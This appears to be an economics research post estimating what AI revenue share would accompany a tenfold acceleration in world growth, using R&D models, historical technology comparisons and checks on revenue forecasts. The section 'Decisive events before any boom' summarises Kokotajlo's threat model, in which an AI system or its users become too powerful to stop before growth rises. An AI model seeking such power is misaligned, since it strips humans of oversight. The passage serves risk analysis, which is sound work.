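*End of Year Edition* (Bonaglia, Rivera León and colleagues, 2025), written for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, estimates that spending on research and development (R&D) rose from 1.48% of world output in 2000 to about 2% in 2024. WIPO expects R&D spending to reach $3.4 trillion in 2026, according to Xinhua's *AI reshapes innovation investment as deep-science startups boom* (2026). That is 2.9% of a GWP of $118 trillion, but the two figures probably use different kinds of dollars. WIPO valued its 2024 total at purchasing power parity, and the world economy is also much larger when measured that way.

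R&D is growing slightly faster than GDP, according to The Straits Times' *AI driving up innovation investment, says UN* (2026), so 2% is still about right for its share of GWP, or $2.4 trillion a year today. The share is probably a little higher at market exchange rates, because rich countries count for more and tend to do more research. The United States spends 3.45% of its GDP on R&D, while most countries spend less than 1%.

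The 2% is a rough upper limit on what AI companies could earn by doing all of today's research. It is about ten times their present revenue, but a fifth of the $12 trillion at the lower end of the range from Hulten's theorem. They would earn less than 2%, since research budgets also pay for laboratories, materials and equipment. They could earn more than 2% only if cheaper research led companies and governments to buy a lot more of it.

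### How research becomes growth

Economists often describe the production of new ideas with the equation

growth of technology = *c* × *S* / *A*^*β*

where *A* is the level of technology, *c* is a constant and *S* is effective research effort, meaning the amount of research that people and machines do, adjusted for how good they are at it. The exponent *β* measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. Growth stays constant only if *S* grows as fast as *A*^*β*, so in the long run

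growth of technology = growth of research effort / *β*

For technology to improve ten times as fast, research effort therefore has to grow ten times as fast, whatever the value of *β*.

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 how quickly ideas become harder to find. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett write in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that these results imply 1% more research spending eventually raises output by about 0.3%. This makes *β* about 3.3, so each time technology doubles, keeping it growing at the same rate takes ten times as much research effort.

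World R&D spending, adjusted for inflation, nearly tripled between 2000 and 2024, growing about 4.5% a year. With *β* at 3.3, this gives technology growth of about 1.35% a year, close to the 1.3% used in the capital-share calculations. The match is partly luck, because some of the extra spending went on higher pay for researchers rather than more research.

With a capital share of one third, total growth of 30% a year requires technology to improve by about 19% a year and research effort to grow by about 64% a year. If the price of research stayed the same, research would take up all of GWP within about 17 years. But if the world kept spending 2% of GWP on research, the budget would grow by 30% a year along with the economy, and the price of research would only have to fall by about 21% a year.

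AI prices have been falling much faster than that. In September 2026, David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI estimated the decline at 13-fold a year, close to the 16-fold decline that Korinek and McKelvey found.

Suppose that AI now does 1% as much research as people do, at the same cost per unit of research. AI companies' sales to researchers would be $24 billion a year, or 0.02% of GWP. If those sales stayed at $24 billion a year while each dollar bought 13 times as much research as the year before, AI would do more research than all human scientists within two years. By the end of the third year, technology growth would be about 20% a year, enough for 30% total growth once investment had caught up.

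However, research effort has to keep growing faster than it did before. If effort became ten times as large overnight and then grew at its old rate, technology growth would jump to 13.5%, but it would fall below 7% within three years and to about 3% after ten, because researchers would quickly use up the easier ideas.

The $24 billion example also assumes that AI can fully replace human researchers and that research requires only thinking. David Owen and Lynette Bye, also writing for Epoch AI, concluded in October 2026 that AI could not yet automate even AI research. Research spending isn't booming either. It grew by a little over 3.3% in 2025, according to Xinhua, below its average growth rate since 2000. Sacha Wunsch-Vincent, who co-edits WIPO's innovation index, said that many drug, car and construction companies were cutting back on research, according to The Straits Times. But spending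 would be a poor early sign, because cheaper AI could increase the amount of research without increasing spending.

### Whether research would come first

Erdil and Barnett agree that AI could speed up growth tenfold or more, but they expect most of the acceleration to come from automating ordinary work. They first argue that R&D explains little of past growth. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that privately funded R&D added about 0.2 percentage points a year to American TFP growth between 1988 and 2022. Erdil and Barnett put the total at 0.4 points when public research is included, which is half of TFP growth and about a fifth of labour productivity growth. The rest of labour productivity growth came from more capital per worker, better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

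If research contributes 0.4 percentage points a year to growth, making research ten times as fast adds 3.6 points, or about 5 after the extra investment that better technology brings. This fits Erdil and Barnett's view that AI used only for research would add at least a few percentage points to growth. To add the full 27 points, research would have to become about 46 times as fast. If research instead accounts for all improvement in technology, as Bloom and colleagues assumed, a tenfold speed-up adds about 18 points.

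Erdil and Barnett call that assumption unsupported, because productivity varies between countries and periods for many other reasons. But 0.4 points is probably too low. Knowledge that spreads between firms often began as research, so without new research there would eventually be less to spread.

Much of a researcher's job is also physical. Erdil and Barnett judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for only six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do. Of the five most important tasks, only one qualified. The others included preparing tissue samples and handling toxic materials safely. These judgments were their own guesses. When they extended the exercise to 12 research occupations, they asked an AI model to classify the tasks.

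Even if AI makes thinking cheap, researchers might therefore still have to wait for experiments. To gauge how much this could slow them down, Erdil and Barnett use an estimate that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. If the same figure applies to research, and thinking and experiments each make up half of its cost, even an unlimited supply of thinking would make research effort only about five times as large. Technology growth would stay below 7% a year and decline again as ideas became harder to find. Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that nobody has a good estimate of this elasticity for AI research, so the limit could be much higher or lower.

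Robots and automated laboratories could remove some of these bottlenecks. But by then AI would also be able to do much of the physical and office work in other industries, and companies would presumably buy it for that. Erdil and Barnett note that the United States spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on R&D labour. They add that companies keep only a small part of the benefits of their research as profit. This helps explain how research AI could have a large effect on growth while earning little, but it also gives AI companies a reason to sell to other customers first.

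On this view, a tenfold acceleration would come after a large rise in AI revenue. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) estimates that AI revenue would be about $20 trillion a year, or 17% of GWP, once AI had automated all remote work. He starts with the 46% of American wages that go to jobs people can do from home, or $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces about a quarter of GWP, so he multiplies by four to get roughly $30 trillion for the world. He lowers this to $20 trillion because most countries have fewer such jobs.

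Erdil's $20 trillion is an estimate of what people now earn for this work, so competition among AI companies could make their revenue much lower. His argument about the order of events is more convincing than the dollar figure. A system that can run a research project from start to finish, dealing with colleagues, software and unexpected problems, should be able to do most office jobs. Keeping such a system off the market until after growth accelerated would take unusual restraint or a government order.

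### Internal use and free models

AI companies use some of their AI themselves instead of selling it. A developer makes no sale when it uses its own model to write software or plan experiments, or when it uses computing to train new models. Korinek and McKelvey's estimate of $274 billion for the American AI industry's output in 2025 includes training, while the generative AI market had revenue of $110 billion in the year to June 2026. The two figures cover different things, but they suggest that the industry produces a good deal more AI than it sells.

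If AI companies used computing worth 1% of GWP for their own research, somebody would still have to pay or lend them about $1.2 trillion a year. That money might not appear in revenue figures, but it would appear in figures on investment and borrowing.

The exception is a sudden improvement in software, which could let developers do far more with the computers they already own. Erdil gives about a 10% chance that, at some point in the decade from 2025, algorithms will improve ten times as fast as usual for at least a few months while the amount of computing no more than doubles. AI revenue might hardly change during those months, but world output would hardly change either, because better algorithms add to output only once people use them to produce something.

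Secrecy could hold back growth as well as revenue. Kokotajlo's 2020 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, describes a cold war in which rival superpowers keep most of the world's best AI research to themselves. In this scenario, the technology could accelerate world growth but doesn't, because no one else can buy it.

Models that anyone can download for free lower AI revenue in a different way. In the earlier Cursor example, the model company keeps $30 of the customer's $100. If Cursor switched to an equally good free model and passed on the saving, the customer would pay $70 for the same work. A customer that ran the free model on its own servers, like the bank discussed earlier, would generate no AI revenue.

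Internal use and free models could together make the required revenue much smaller. Suppose that a tenfold acceleration needs AI worth 10% of GWP, but AI companies sell only a third of it. AI revenue would then be 3.3% of GWP, or about $3.9 trillion a year. That is a third of the usual estimate but still about 17 times today's revenue.

### Deciding whether AI caused the growth

Growth could in principle rise tenfold while software's share of the economy stayed the same, even if the new growth depended on software. Cotra's definition of transformative AI requires the software to cause the acceleration, but if AI revenue stayed small, it might be hard to tell whether AI was responsible.

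If world growth rose to 30% while AI revenue stayed at 0.2% of GWP, AI revenue would grow by only 30% a year, after more than quadrupling at the two largest companies in 2026. Anyone who tracked AI by its revenue would think the industry had slowed down just as the world economy accelerated.

Ordinary growth accounting would attribute almost none of the growth to AI, because an industry that makes up 0.2% of GWP and grows by 30% contributes only 0.06 percentage points. But growth might fall back to 3% without AI, and by that measure AI would be responsible for all 27 extra points. The same might be true of laboratories and electricity. If the acceleration needs all three, each is responsible for 27 points, and the contributions add up to 81.

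Existing software raises the same problem. The world economy could hardly have grown as much as it has since the 1940s without computers, but few people would credit them with all of that growth, since it had many other causes.

One solution is to credit the acceleration to whatever changed. Laboratories and electricity existed long before it, so they cannot explain why it happened when it did. Kokotajlo makes a related argument by elimination. He thinks it unlikely that other technologies that might speed up world growth, such as fusion power, space mining and 3D printing, would do so within twenty years. If robots did, he would still credit AI, because they would depend on advances in machine vision and control.

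This works well for a rise to 30%, which has no other plausible cause at present. It works less well for a rise from 3% to 5%, which might also come from cheap energy or rapid catch-up by poorer countries. Then it would help to know whether the industries and research fields that adopted AI early also sped up before the others.

### Decisive events before any boom

Even a perfect measure of AI's effect on growth might come too late for some purposes. Kokotajlo is mainly concerned with what he calls the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. This could happen if an AI system, or a group of people using one, became too powerful for others to stop. He argues that this point could easily come before world growth accelerates, though it could also come years afterwards.

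Kokotajlo's main reason is that gaining power and raising world output may require different abilities and take different amounts of time. To speed up the world economy, AI has to be cheap enough to replace workers in many industries. Companies then have to design products, build factories and compete with established firms, which could take years. Gaining political influence might require only one very capable system. Kokotajlo imagines one that costs $1 million a day to run, far too much for ordinary work. A year of use at that price would add $365 million to AI revenue, or 0.0003% of GWP.

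Kokotajlo also notes that by 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, yet GWP still seemed to be following its old trend. Its growth did not pick up much until around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on this comparison. In a discussion of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* on the Effective Altruism Forum, he agreed that the GDP of the most advanced countries is a better measure than GWP, since growth would probably accelerate there first, but he thought most of his points still held.

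One objection is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can be dangerous, so some acceleration should come first. Kokotajlo answers that growth would noticeably accelerate only if AI took over an unusually large fraction of human tasks, perhaps 30%. He thinks AI might well have the abilities needed for a point of no return by then. The 30% is only an illustration, and whether dangerous abilities would be among the first 30% or the last is a question about AI rather than economics.

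AI revenue might give more warning than growth does. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, weaker AI systems are extremely profitable and people are alarmed about AI before the point of no return, but world growth is still normal because new technology takes years to spread. Growth then jumps from 3% a year to 300%, with no period at 30% in between. Someone watching AI sales would have had several years of warning that someone waiting for a tenfold acceleration would not get.

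In another scenario, a government takes over the country's main computing centres and builds an AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI is too expensive to have much effect on the economy, and a government project does not have to sell anything, so neither growth nor revenue would reveal much about the AI.

Kokotajlo accepts that the market value of the leading AI projects is a significantly better indicator than GWP. Share prices depend on the profits investors expect, so they can rise years before the revenue arrives. But they can also rise because investors are too optimistic, and a secret government project has no share price.

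## Checking the answer against steam, railways, electricity and computing

The required revenue shares so far depend on assumptions about multipliers, prices and elasticities. Past technologies provide a check that needs fewer of these assumptions, because economic historians have estimated both their size and their contribution to growth. Dividing a technology's contribution to growth by its share of GDP gives the percentage points of growth it added per percentage point of GDP share. Dividing 27 percentage points of growth by that ratio gives the GDP share that AI would need if it affected growth in the same way.

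### Shares and growth contributions

Most of the figures come from the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who used the same method, growth accounting, for steam, electricity and computing. This method adds the effect of using more of the new equipment to the effect of producing it more efficiently.

*The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) bases its computing figures on the work of Federal Reserve economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel. Between 1996 and 2000, computer hardware earned 1.8% of American income, and the stock of hardware grew by about 36% a year. Multiplying the two gives a contribution of 0.65 percentage points to annual growth. Software contributed about 0.55 points and communication equipment 0.16. Rising productivity among the makers of computers and chips, weighted by their sales as in Hulten's theorem, added another 0.5 points, bringing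 the total to 1.86 points.

The 1.8% is the income that computers earn for their owners, rather than sales. Growth accountants estimate this income because a firm that owns its computers pays nobody to use them. AI customers mostly pay for use, so AI revenue is more like this income than like computer makers' sales. For cotton and railways, the industry's own sales are the closer match to AI revenue.

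The table's cotton figures come from the same paper, the electricity figures from *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2002), and the rest from *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003). "Computing" includes software and communication equipment.

| Technology | Share of GDP | Points of growth a year | Growth points per point of share | Share needed for 27 points |
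|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton, Britain, 1830–60 | 10% (sales) | 0.2 | 0.02 | 1,350% |
| Steam engines, Britain, 1850–70 | 1.2% (income) | 0.12 | 0.10 | 270% |
| Railways, Britain, 1850–70 | 4.0% (sales) | 0.26 | 0.07 | 415% |
| Electricity, US, 1899–1929 | 3.0% (income) | 0.54 | 0.18 | 150% |
| Computing, US, 1974–90 | 3.3% (income) | 0.68 | 0.21 | 131% |
| Computing, US, 1996–2001 | 6.3% (income) | 1.79 | 0.28 | 95% |

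The cotton estimate is the crudest. Productivity in the industry rose by about 2% a year and its sales were about 10% of GDP, so productivity gains in cotton added 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. This leaves out the growth that came from building more mills. For steam engines, Crafts measured the stock of equipment in horsepower and estimated productivity from the falling cost of running an engine. Growth in the stock and gains in productivity each account for about half of steam's 0.12 points.

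The choice of share matters most for the American technologies. If we used the sales of equipment makers and power companies instead of the income the equipment earned, the required share would fall to 85% for electricity and 38% for computing after 1995. But the matching figure for AI would then be closer to the sales of chips and servers than to AI revenue.

Estimates for computing in the late 1990s also changed as new data arrived. Successive versions of Oliner and Sichel's work give 1.45 points for 1996–99, 1.86 for 1996–2000 and 1.79 for 1996–2001. Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh found only 1.07 points for 1995–98, mainly because they used a broader definition of income, of which computing is a smaller share. With computing at 6.3% of income, these estimates give required shares between about 90% and 160%. Some economists thought the boom of those years exaggerated computing's effect.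 If so, the required share would be higher.

The comparison also favors computing because American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, which nobody has done for steam engines or electric motors. Crafts estimates that the adjustment raised computing's contribution before 1995 by a little under 0.2 percentage points a year. Without the adjustment, computing would have been about as important as electricity.

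### Shares above 100%

No industry can be larger than the whole economy, so a required share above 100% means a technology with that record could not accelerate growth tenfold at any size. The growth a technology adds for each point of its share of the economy is roughly the speed at which it spreads and improves. Productivity in cotton rose by 2% a year, so even a country that produced nothing but cotton would have gained only 2 percentage points of growth from it.

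AI would therefore have to improve faster than these technologies did, as well as become larger. At 10% of GWP, it would have to add 2.7 percentage points to growth for each percentage point of its share of GWP, almost ten times as much as computing did in its best years. That is possible in principle. In Crafts's figures, productivity rose fastest in American chipmaking, by 49% a year in the late 1990s. The 16-fold yearly fall in AI prices would correspond to a productivity increase of 1,500% a year, although customers probably gain much less.

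The contributions in the table may be too low, because they leave out most of the ways a technology can help the rest of the economy. Suppose instead that each technology deserved credit for all growth in output per worker at the time, which is far too generous. AI would still have to make up more than a third of the economy: 38% based on electricity, about 60% based on steam engines and railways together in mid-nineteenth-century Britain, and 70% based on computing in 1996–2001.

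### Railways and the social saving

Economic historians first measured the importance of railways in another way. In the 1960s, Robert Fogel asked how much more it would have cost to move the same goods between the same places without American railways. The extra cost is called the social saving:

social saving = (price of the next-best transport − price by rail) × quantity moved by rail

If a million people can buy something for $8 instead of $10, the social saving is $2 million (Leunig 2010, *Social savings*). Historians usually express the saving as a percentage of national income.

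Fogel concluded that rail freight saved at most 4.7% of American national income in 1890. The saving was surprisingly small because goods could have gone cheaply by boat instead. Fogel used detailed maps to plan another 5,000 miles of canals that he thought would have been worth building without railways. If horse-drawn wagons had been the only alternative, the saving would have been about a third of national income. Albert Fishlow, who also studied American railways, believed the true saving was at least 10%. For England and Wales, G. R. Hawke found a saving of 4.1% in 1865, and James Foreman-Peck later estimated 10.2% for 1890.

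These gains took decades to build up. Spread over the 60 years after the first American railways opened, Fogel's 4.7% is less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Hawke's 4.1% over 35 years is about 0.12 points a year. British railways had sales of about 4% of GDP, so Hawke's estimate implies about 0.03 percentage points of annual growth for each 1% of GDP in sales. At that ratio, AI revenue would have to be around 900% of GDP to match a tenfold acceleration in growth.

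The table's railway contribution is larger than the one implied by the social saving because growth accounting also includes the effect of investing in railways. The social saving leaves that out, since investors could have put their money into something else, so it better measures how much railways sped up economic growth.

Both methods miss some benefits. Paul David argued that cheap transport allowed factories to grow and lower their own costs, and that the full benefit could be ten times the social saving. Leunig accepts the principle but points out that David gave no examples of industries where this happened. A factor of ten is also too high for Britain. Railways' own productivity gains contributed 0.14 percentage points a year between 1850 and 1870, and ten times that would be nearly twice the productivity growth of the entire British economy.

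The social saving is also too high in one respect, because it assumes people would have shipped just as much at the old prices. *Social Savings as a Measure of The Contribution of a New Technology* (Crafts, 2004) suggests that allowing for lower demand would roughly halve the freight estimates.

Dividing the social saving by railway revenue gives a rough value multiplier. In Hawke's estimate, freight customers saved about £1 for every £1 of railway revenue, and Foreman-Peck's estimate for 1890 gives about £1.70. The revenue includes passenger fares, so the saving per pound of freight revenue was higher. *Time is money* (Leunig 2006) estimates that passengers' savings on fares and time were worth 14% of national income by 1912, more than twice railway revenue. Adding the freight and passenger savings gives a multiplier of about 4, but GDP leaves out much of the time saved. The multiplier of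 10 in Greenblatt's forecast would therefore be well above what railways achieved.

A new way of organising production can have a faster effect. Leunig calculates that Ford's production line made a Model T $786 cheaper in 1916 than in 1909, after inflation. Ford sold 577,036 of them in 1916, so the social saving was $453 million, or about 1% of American GDP. At $360 each, sales were a little under 0.5% of GDP. Spread over seven years, the saving added about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth for each percentage point of GDP in sales, similar to computing. At that ratio, AI revenue would need to be nearly 90% of GDP. The true gain was smaller, since Ford would have sold far fewer cars at the old price.

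Railways mattered more in countries with few canals. Their estimated social saving in Mexico was 31.5% of national income in 1910, but that adds only about one percentage point a year to growth if it built up over 30 years. AI's effect will also depend on how expensive the alternatives are, and should be largest for work that few people can do or that costs a lot today.

Foreigners bought about half of Britain's cotton output, so much of the benefit went abroad as the price of cotton goods fell by more than 80% relative to other prices between 1770 and 1841. Knick Harley estimated that the industry's growth was worth about 11% of British income in 1841, and would have been worth 25% if export prices had not fallen. The larger figure suits a target based on world growth better, because world growth includes the gains of foreign customers. Spread over 60 years, it is still less than half a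 percentage point a year.

### Delays in adoption

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004) estimates that steam added only about 0.01 percentage points a year to British growth before 1800 and 0.02 between 1800 and 1830. Its estimated contribution, including railways, peaked at 0.38 points a year between 1850 and 1870, about a hundred years after Watt's invention.

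The main reason for the delay was cost. Watt's engines ran at low pressure and used a lot of coal, so water power remained cheaper for most users. High-pressure engines used about 60% less coal, but they required better boilers, which became practical for textile mills only in the 1840s. The yearly cost of one steam horsepower fell from about £20 in 1830 to £8 in 1870 and £4 in 1910. Even in 1870, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power, while farms and most services used hardly any.

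Railways had an effect sooner because investors built them quickly. By 1855, they were worth 30% of British GDP. American railway investment reached 2.6% of GDP in 1854, according to the White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*. The $700 billion that the largest technology companies may spend on AI infrastructure in 2026 is about 2.3% of American GDP. Railway investment on a similar scale did not lead to anything like a tenfold acceleration of growth.

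The best-known study of such delays is Paul David's work on electricity. Commercial power stations opened in the 1880s, but electricity did not raise American productivity much until the 1920s. Factories had been built around a central steam engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Replacing the engine with a large electric motor saved little. Productivity rose more when firms gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange machines to suit the work and build cheaper buildings.

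Productivity growth in American manufacturing rose from 0.5% a year between 1899 and 1919 to 5.3% a year in the following decade. Paul David and Gavin Wright attributed 2.4 percentage points of the 5.3% to giving each machine its own electric motor. Since manufacturing made up about 30% of GDP, this added roughly 0.7 points to growth in the whole economy. Electricity's total contribution to growth in the 1920s was 0.98 points, or 0.33 points for each percentage point of its share of GDP. At that ratio, AI's share of GDP would have to be 83%.

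Computing affected growth sooner than steam or electricity did. The economist Robert Solow said in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and many economists tried to explain why. Crafts thinks they expected too much too soon. Computing was already contributing more to growth than steam ever had, but it was still a small part of the economy.

Even so, the IMF (2025) points out that firms had to change their administration to benefit from computers, just as they had to rearrange factories to benefit from electricity. If AI requires similar changes, its current effect on growth is a poor guide to its later effect. The delay while firms make those changes would also be a problem for forecasts based on rapid revenue growth. If AI revenue kept tripling every year, it would reach about half of today's GWP in five years. If the benefits took five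 years to appear, customers would have spent those sums before they knew what the first purchases had achieved.

### The internet

The internet industry is a more recent example of very fast growth. Erdil puts the worldwide revenue of internet companies at less than $1 billion in 1990, $800 billion in 2000 and less than $10 trillion in 2025. Revenue doubled about once a year in the 1990s, but growth then slowed sharply. Erdil thinks revenue has doubled at most twice since 2000, after adjusting for inflation. Two doublings would bring it to about $6 trillion in today's prices, or 5% of GWP, while his upper bound of $10 trillion would be 8.5%.

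Erdil does not give a source for these figures or explain what counts as an internet company. His figure for 2000, $800 billion, is about 2.4% of that year's GWP, which seems too high for a narrow definition. Bayoumi and Haacker of the IMF, whose data Crafts reproduces, estimated that spending on information technology in the late 1990s was 2.4% of GDP in the United States, 1.6% in Germany and 1.2% in Japan. Companies that operated only on the internet could hardly have earned more than the world was spending on information technology. Amazon's sales in 2000 were under $3 billion. Erdil's figure therefore probably includes much of the telecommunications and computer industries, or the full price of goods ordered online. If so, it is more comparable to total spending on AI, including chips and data centres, than to AI revenue.

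Whatever the figures include, world growth did not accelerate much as internet revenue rose. If revenue doubled to $800 billion in 2000, the increase equaled about 1.2% of gross world product. World growth was above average that year but fell back in 2001, and it has never returned to the rates of the 1960s for long.

Erdil's figures don't measure how much of world growth came from the internet. As an upper limit, suppose it caused all 3 points of current growth. With internet revenue between 5% and 8.5% of GWP, each point of that share would have added 0.35 to 0.6 points of growth, and AI revenue would need to be 45% to 77% of GWP. The internet's real contribution was surely much smaller, so the required share on this basis would be much higher.

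### If AI replaces workers

These comparisons may not apply to AI, because earlier technologies mostly complemented human labour. A steam engine could power a mill, but every new mill also needed workers, and the workforce grew slowly. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, notes that technologies such as electricity and the computer transformed economies very gradually, but argues that AI could be more revolutionary if it eventually takes over human work.

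The estimates in the White House report depend heavily on how much human work AI replaces. For AI that replaces only part of it, they range from about 1% to 45% of GDP, mostly over ten years. For AI that could do every human task, the report cites a 2001 calculation by the economist Robin Hanson in which the economy grows by 45% every year.

Past technologies also replaced many workers. Agriculture employed 43% of American workers in 1860 and 1.2% in 2015, but people moved into other jobs, many of which had not existed before. If AI replaces office workers who then become nurses or electricians, the historical ratios could still be a reasonable guide. They would be a poor guide if AI and robots could also do most of the jobs that people moved into.

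Suppose that, in that case, AI workers earned 70% of all income, the share that goes to human and artificial labour in Erdil and Besiroglu's model, and that their number grew by 36% a year, as the stock of computer hardware did in the late 1990s. By growth accounting, they would add 25 points to annual growth, close to the 27 that a tenfold acceleration needs. But this is only 0.36 points of growth per point of income share, not much more than the 0.28 for computing in the table. Replacing labour makes a tenfold acceleration possible mainly because AI can then earn most of the economy's income. The possibility of replacing labour is therefore a good reason to think AI's share could reach 70%, but a weak reason to think 5% would be enough. Even if AI workers earned 70% of all income, AI companies' own revenue could be far lower than 70% of GWP.

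The historical ratios could also be misleading if AI changed how people make discoveries. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, argues that the Industrial Revolution was essentially the "invention of a new method of invention" rather than a quick rise in productivity. The table covers only what particular technologies contributed while in use, so it captures little of the value of a better way to invent the next one. In Britain, though, the new method was slow to affect growth. Crafts estimates that output per worker grew less than half a percentage point a year faster between 1780 and 1860 than in the previous eighty years. The tenfold acceleration on which Cotra based her definition took about 150 years.

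## Judging a claim that a revenue figure implies transformative growth

Forecasters often treat a particular level of annual AI revenue, such as $1 trillion or $10 trillion, as a sign that transformative growth has begun or soon will. The same figure can mean very different things, depending on what it includes and how the forecaster infers growth from revenue.

| Check | Mistake | How it shows |
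|---|---|---|
| What the figure counts | Adding up companies that sell to one another | A market total far above what customers spend on AI |
| Run rate or yearly sales | Dividing a run rate by a full year's GWP | The word "annualised", or one month's sales times 12 |
| Level or yearly increase | Treating high sales as fast growth | A dollar threshold with no growth rate |
| Exchange rates | Dividing sales in market dollars by GWP at purchasing power parity | A GWP of $200 trillion or more |
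| Inflation | Comparing sales in future prices with today's GWP | A forecast for 2030 set against a GWP of $118 trillion |
| Displacement | Treating all AI sales as additional output | No account of what replaced workers do next |
| Link to growth | Leaving the value multiplier or elasticity unstated | A required revenue share with no mention of users' gains |

Some of these mistakes matter less than they seem to while revenue is growing quickly. If revenue grows steadily by a factor of *g* a year, then

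run rate / sales over the past year = ln *g* / (1 − 1/*g*)

The ratio of run rate to revenue over the previous twelve months is 1.65 when revenue triples every year and 2.6 when it grows tenfold. Exponential View's figures for June 2026 gave a ratio of 1.6. At either growth rate, twelve-month revenue reaches the present run rate in less than six months, so confusing the two hardly changes a forecast. If revenue is tripling every year, counting all of it twice brings the forecast date forward by only about eight months.

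Confusing the level of revenue with its increase is a more serious mistake. If AI companies had sales of $10 trillion a year, the increase over the past year would equal 4.2% of today's GWP if their sales had doubled, but less than 0.8% if they had grown by 10%.

Displacement and the link to growth can change the conclusion entirely, and most published claims say little about either.

### Tripling until AI is as large as the world economy

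You and Bye's calculation that AI revenue would match the present world economy in about six years passes the first few checks, because they start with revenue for the whole AI market and count it only once. GWP will also rise, but if it grows by 5% a year in current dollars, AI revenue would take only about three months longer to match it.

In a footnote, You and Bye add that on the same trend, the leading AI companies are less than four years from matching the annual growth of the world economy. If OpenAI and Anthropic's combined sales triple every year from $105 billion, they will reach $3.5 trillion, the usual annual increase in GWP, in 3.2 years. This compares that increase with the level of their sales. The yearly increase in their sales would reach $3.5 trillion after about 3.6 years, so the claim is still correct.

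You and Bye say that a new industry with sales above $10 trillion a year would change the world dramatically, but they otherwise leave the effect on GDP open. World growth is the sum of what AI and the rest of the economy add, so once AI companies add more than 3% of GWP in a year, either the world economy grows faster than usual or other output shrinks. This is the only firm constraint that revenue puts on growth, and it requires no assumptions about multipliers, elasticities or research. The constraint applies to value added at constant prices, which is slightly less than revenue.

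The table starts from today's $236 billion and lets AI sales triple every year while world growth stays at 3%.

| Year | AI sales at the end of the year | Increase, as a share of GWP | Change in other output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.7 trillion | 0.4% | +2.6% |
| 2 | $2.1 trillion | 1.2% | +1.8% |
| 3 | $6.4 trillion | 3.4% | −0.4% |
| 4 | $19 trillion | 9.9% | −7% |
| 5 | $57 trillion | 29% | −30% |

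In the sixth year, AI sales would reach $172 trillion, more than the GWP of $141 trillion, so the two trends cannot both continue that long.

If AI replaced nothing, world growth in the fifth year would be about 28%, almost a tenfold acceleration. But the same AI revenue could also occur with a collapse of everything outside AI, or with anything in between. We would have to look at the rest of the economy to tell these cases apart. Other industries might even produce as much as before while their value added fell, because they were paying AI companies instead of their own staff.

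Ordinary technology companies grow more slowly as they get larger. You and Bye describe a typical pattern in which sales triple in one year, double in the next, then grow by 50%, and later by 20% to 30% a year. If AI revenue followed this pattern from $200 billion, with 25% growth from the fourth year on, it would reach $3.5 trillion after six years, or 3% of today's GWP. The largest annual increase over those six years would be 0.6% of GWP. Even with a value multiplier of 10, that increase would add only about 6 percentage points to world growth.

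So far, growth has not slowed in this way. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and has more than quadrupled again in 2026. Coding agents became much more useful in late 2025, and You and Bye think this may have caused the latest jump. If so, continued growth depends on whether AI becomes similarly useful for other kinds of work.

Critics of revenue extrapolation use the same arithmetic to make it look absurd. Anthropic's run rate rose 300-fold in three years, from $100 million to $30 billion. Six more years at that pace would bring it to $2.7 quadrillion, about 24 times a GWP of $111 trillion. GWP would have to grow by about 70% a year over those six years just to equal Anthropic's revenue. One critic put the required growth at 54% a year, but that compounds to only a 13-fold increase.

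The same critic drew a comparison with an American sandwich chain, claiming that its sales of $4.2 billion, growing by 15% a year, would exceed the size of the US economy within 30 years. At that rate, they would reach about $280 billion in 30 years and take more than 60 years to overtake the US economy, so the chain's growth could slow gradually over decades. Anthropic's trend has to break within a few years, but the arithmetic doesn't show whether that will happen when AI revenue is 0.5% of GWP or 30%.

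### From revenue to AGI

Some forecasters use revenue to predict AGI rather than economic growth. In one version of the argument, a company has AGI if losing its AI systems would slow its AI research more than losing its people would. Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year for three years, to roughly $10 billion at the end of 2025. If tenfold growth continues, its annual revenue will pass $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $10 trillion at the end of 2028. On the assumption that the leading AI company will have revenue between those two figures when it achieves AGI, AGI should arrive between those dates.

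The two figures are 0.08% and 8.5% of today's GWP. This wide range translates to a forecast spanning only two years because the growth rate is so high. If revenue tripled each year, the forecast would span more than four years. Anthropic's latest run rate of $81 billion is not far below the trend. But its revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, equivalent to a factor of 4.7 over a year, and at that pace it would reach $10 trillion around the end of 2029.

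Revenue growth may slow further because companies need computing power to serve customers. If a company's computing power triples every year, it can grow revenue tenfold a year only by earning about 3.3 times as much per chip as the year before. Erdil estimated in 2025 that AI revenue per advanced chip was only about $10,000 a year and had not risen since the release of ChatGPT, so nearly all the industry's revenue growth up to then had come from using more chips.

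The case for the upper figure is that if one company's revenue were around 10% of GWP, the AI industry's revenue would probably be 50% to 100% of GWP, which seems impossible without AGI. At present market shares, that estimate for the industry is too high. Anthropic receives about a third of AI revenue, after removing double counting. If it kept that share and had $10 trillion in sales, the industry's revenue would be about $29 trillion, or 25% of today's GWP.

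The range is too wide to be useful as a claim about growth. When the leading company earns $100 billion, AI's own output can add little to world growth. If the company went from $1 trillion to $10 trillion in one year, it would add 7.6% of today's GWP, so world growth would be at least that high unless other output shrank. But if Anthropic took ten years to reach $10 trillion, growing at a steady rate, its sales would rise by only about 3% of today's GWP in the final year. One defender of the argument accepted that AI not much better than today's might earn that much after a decade of adoption.

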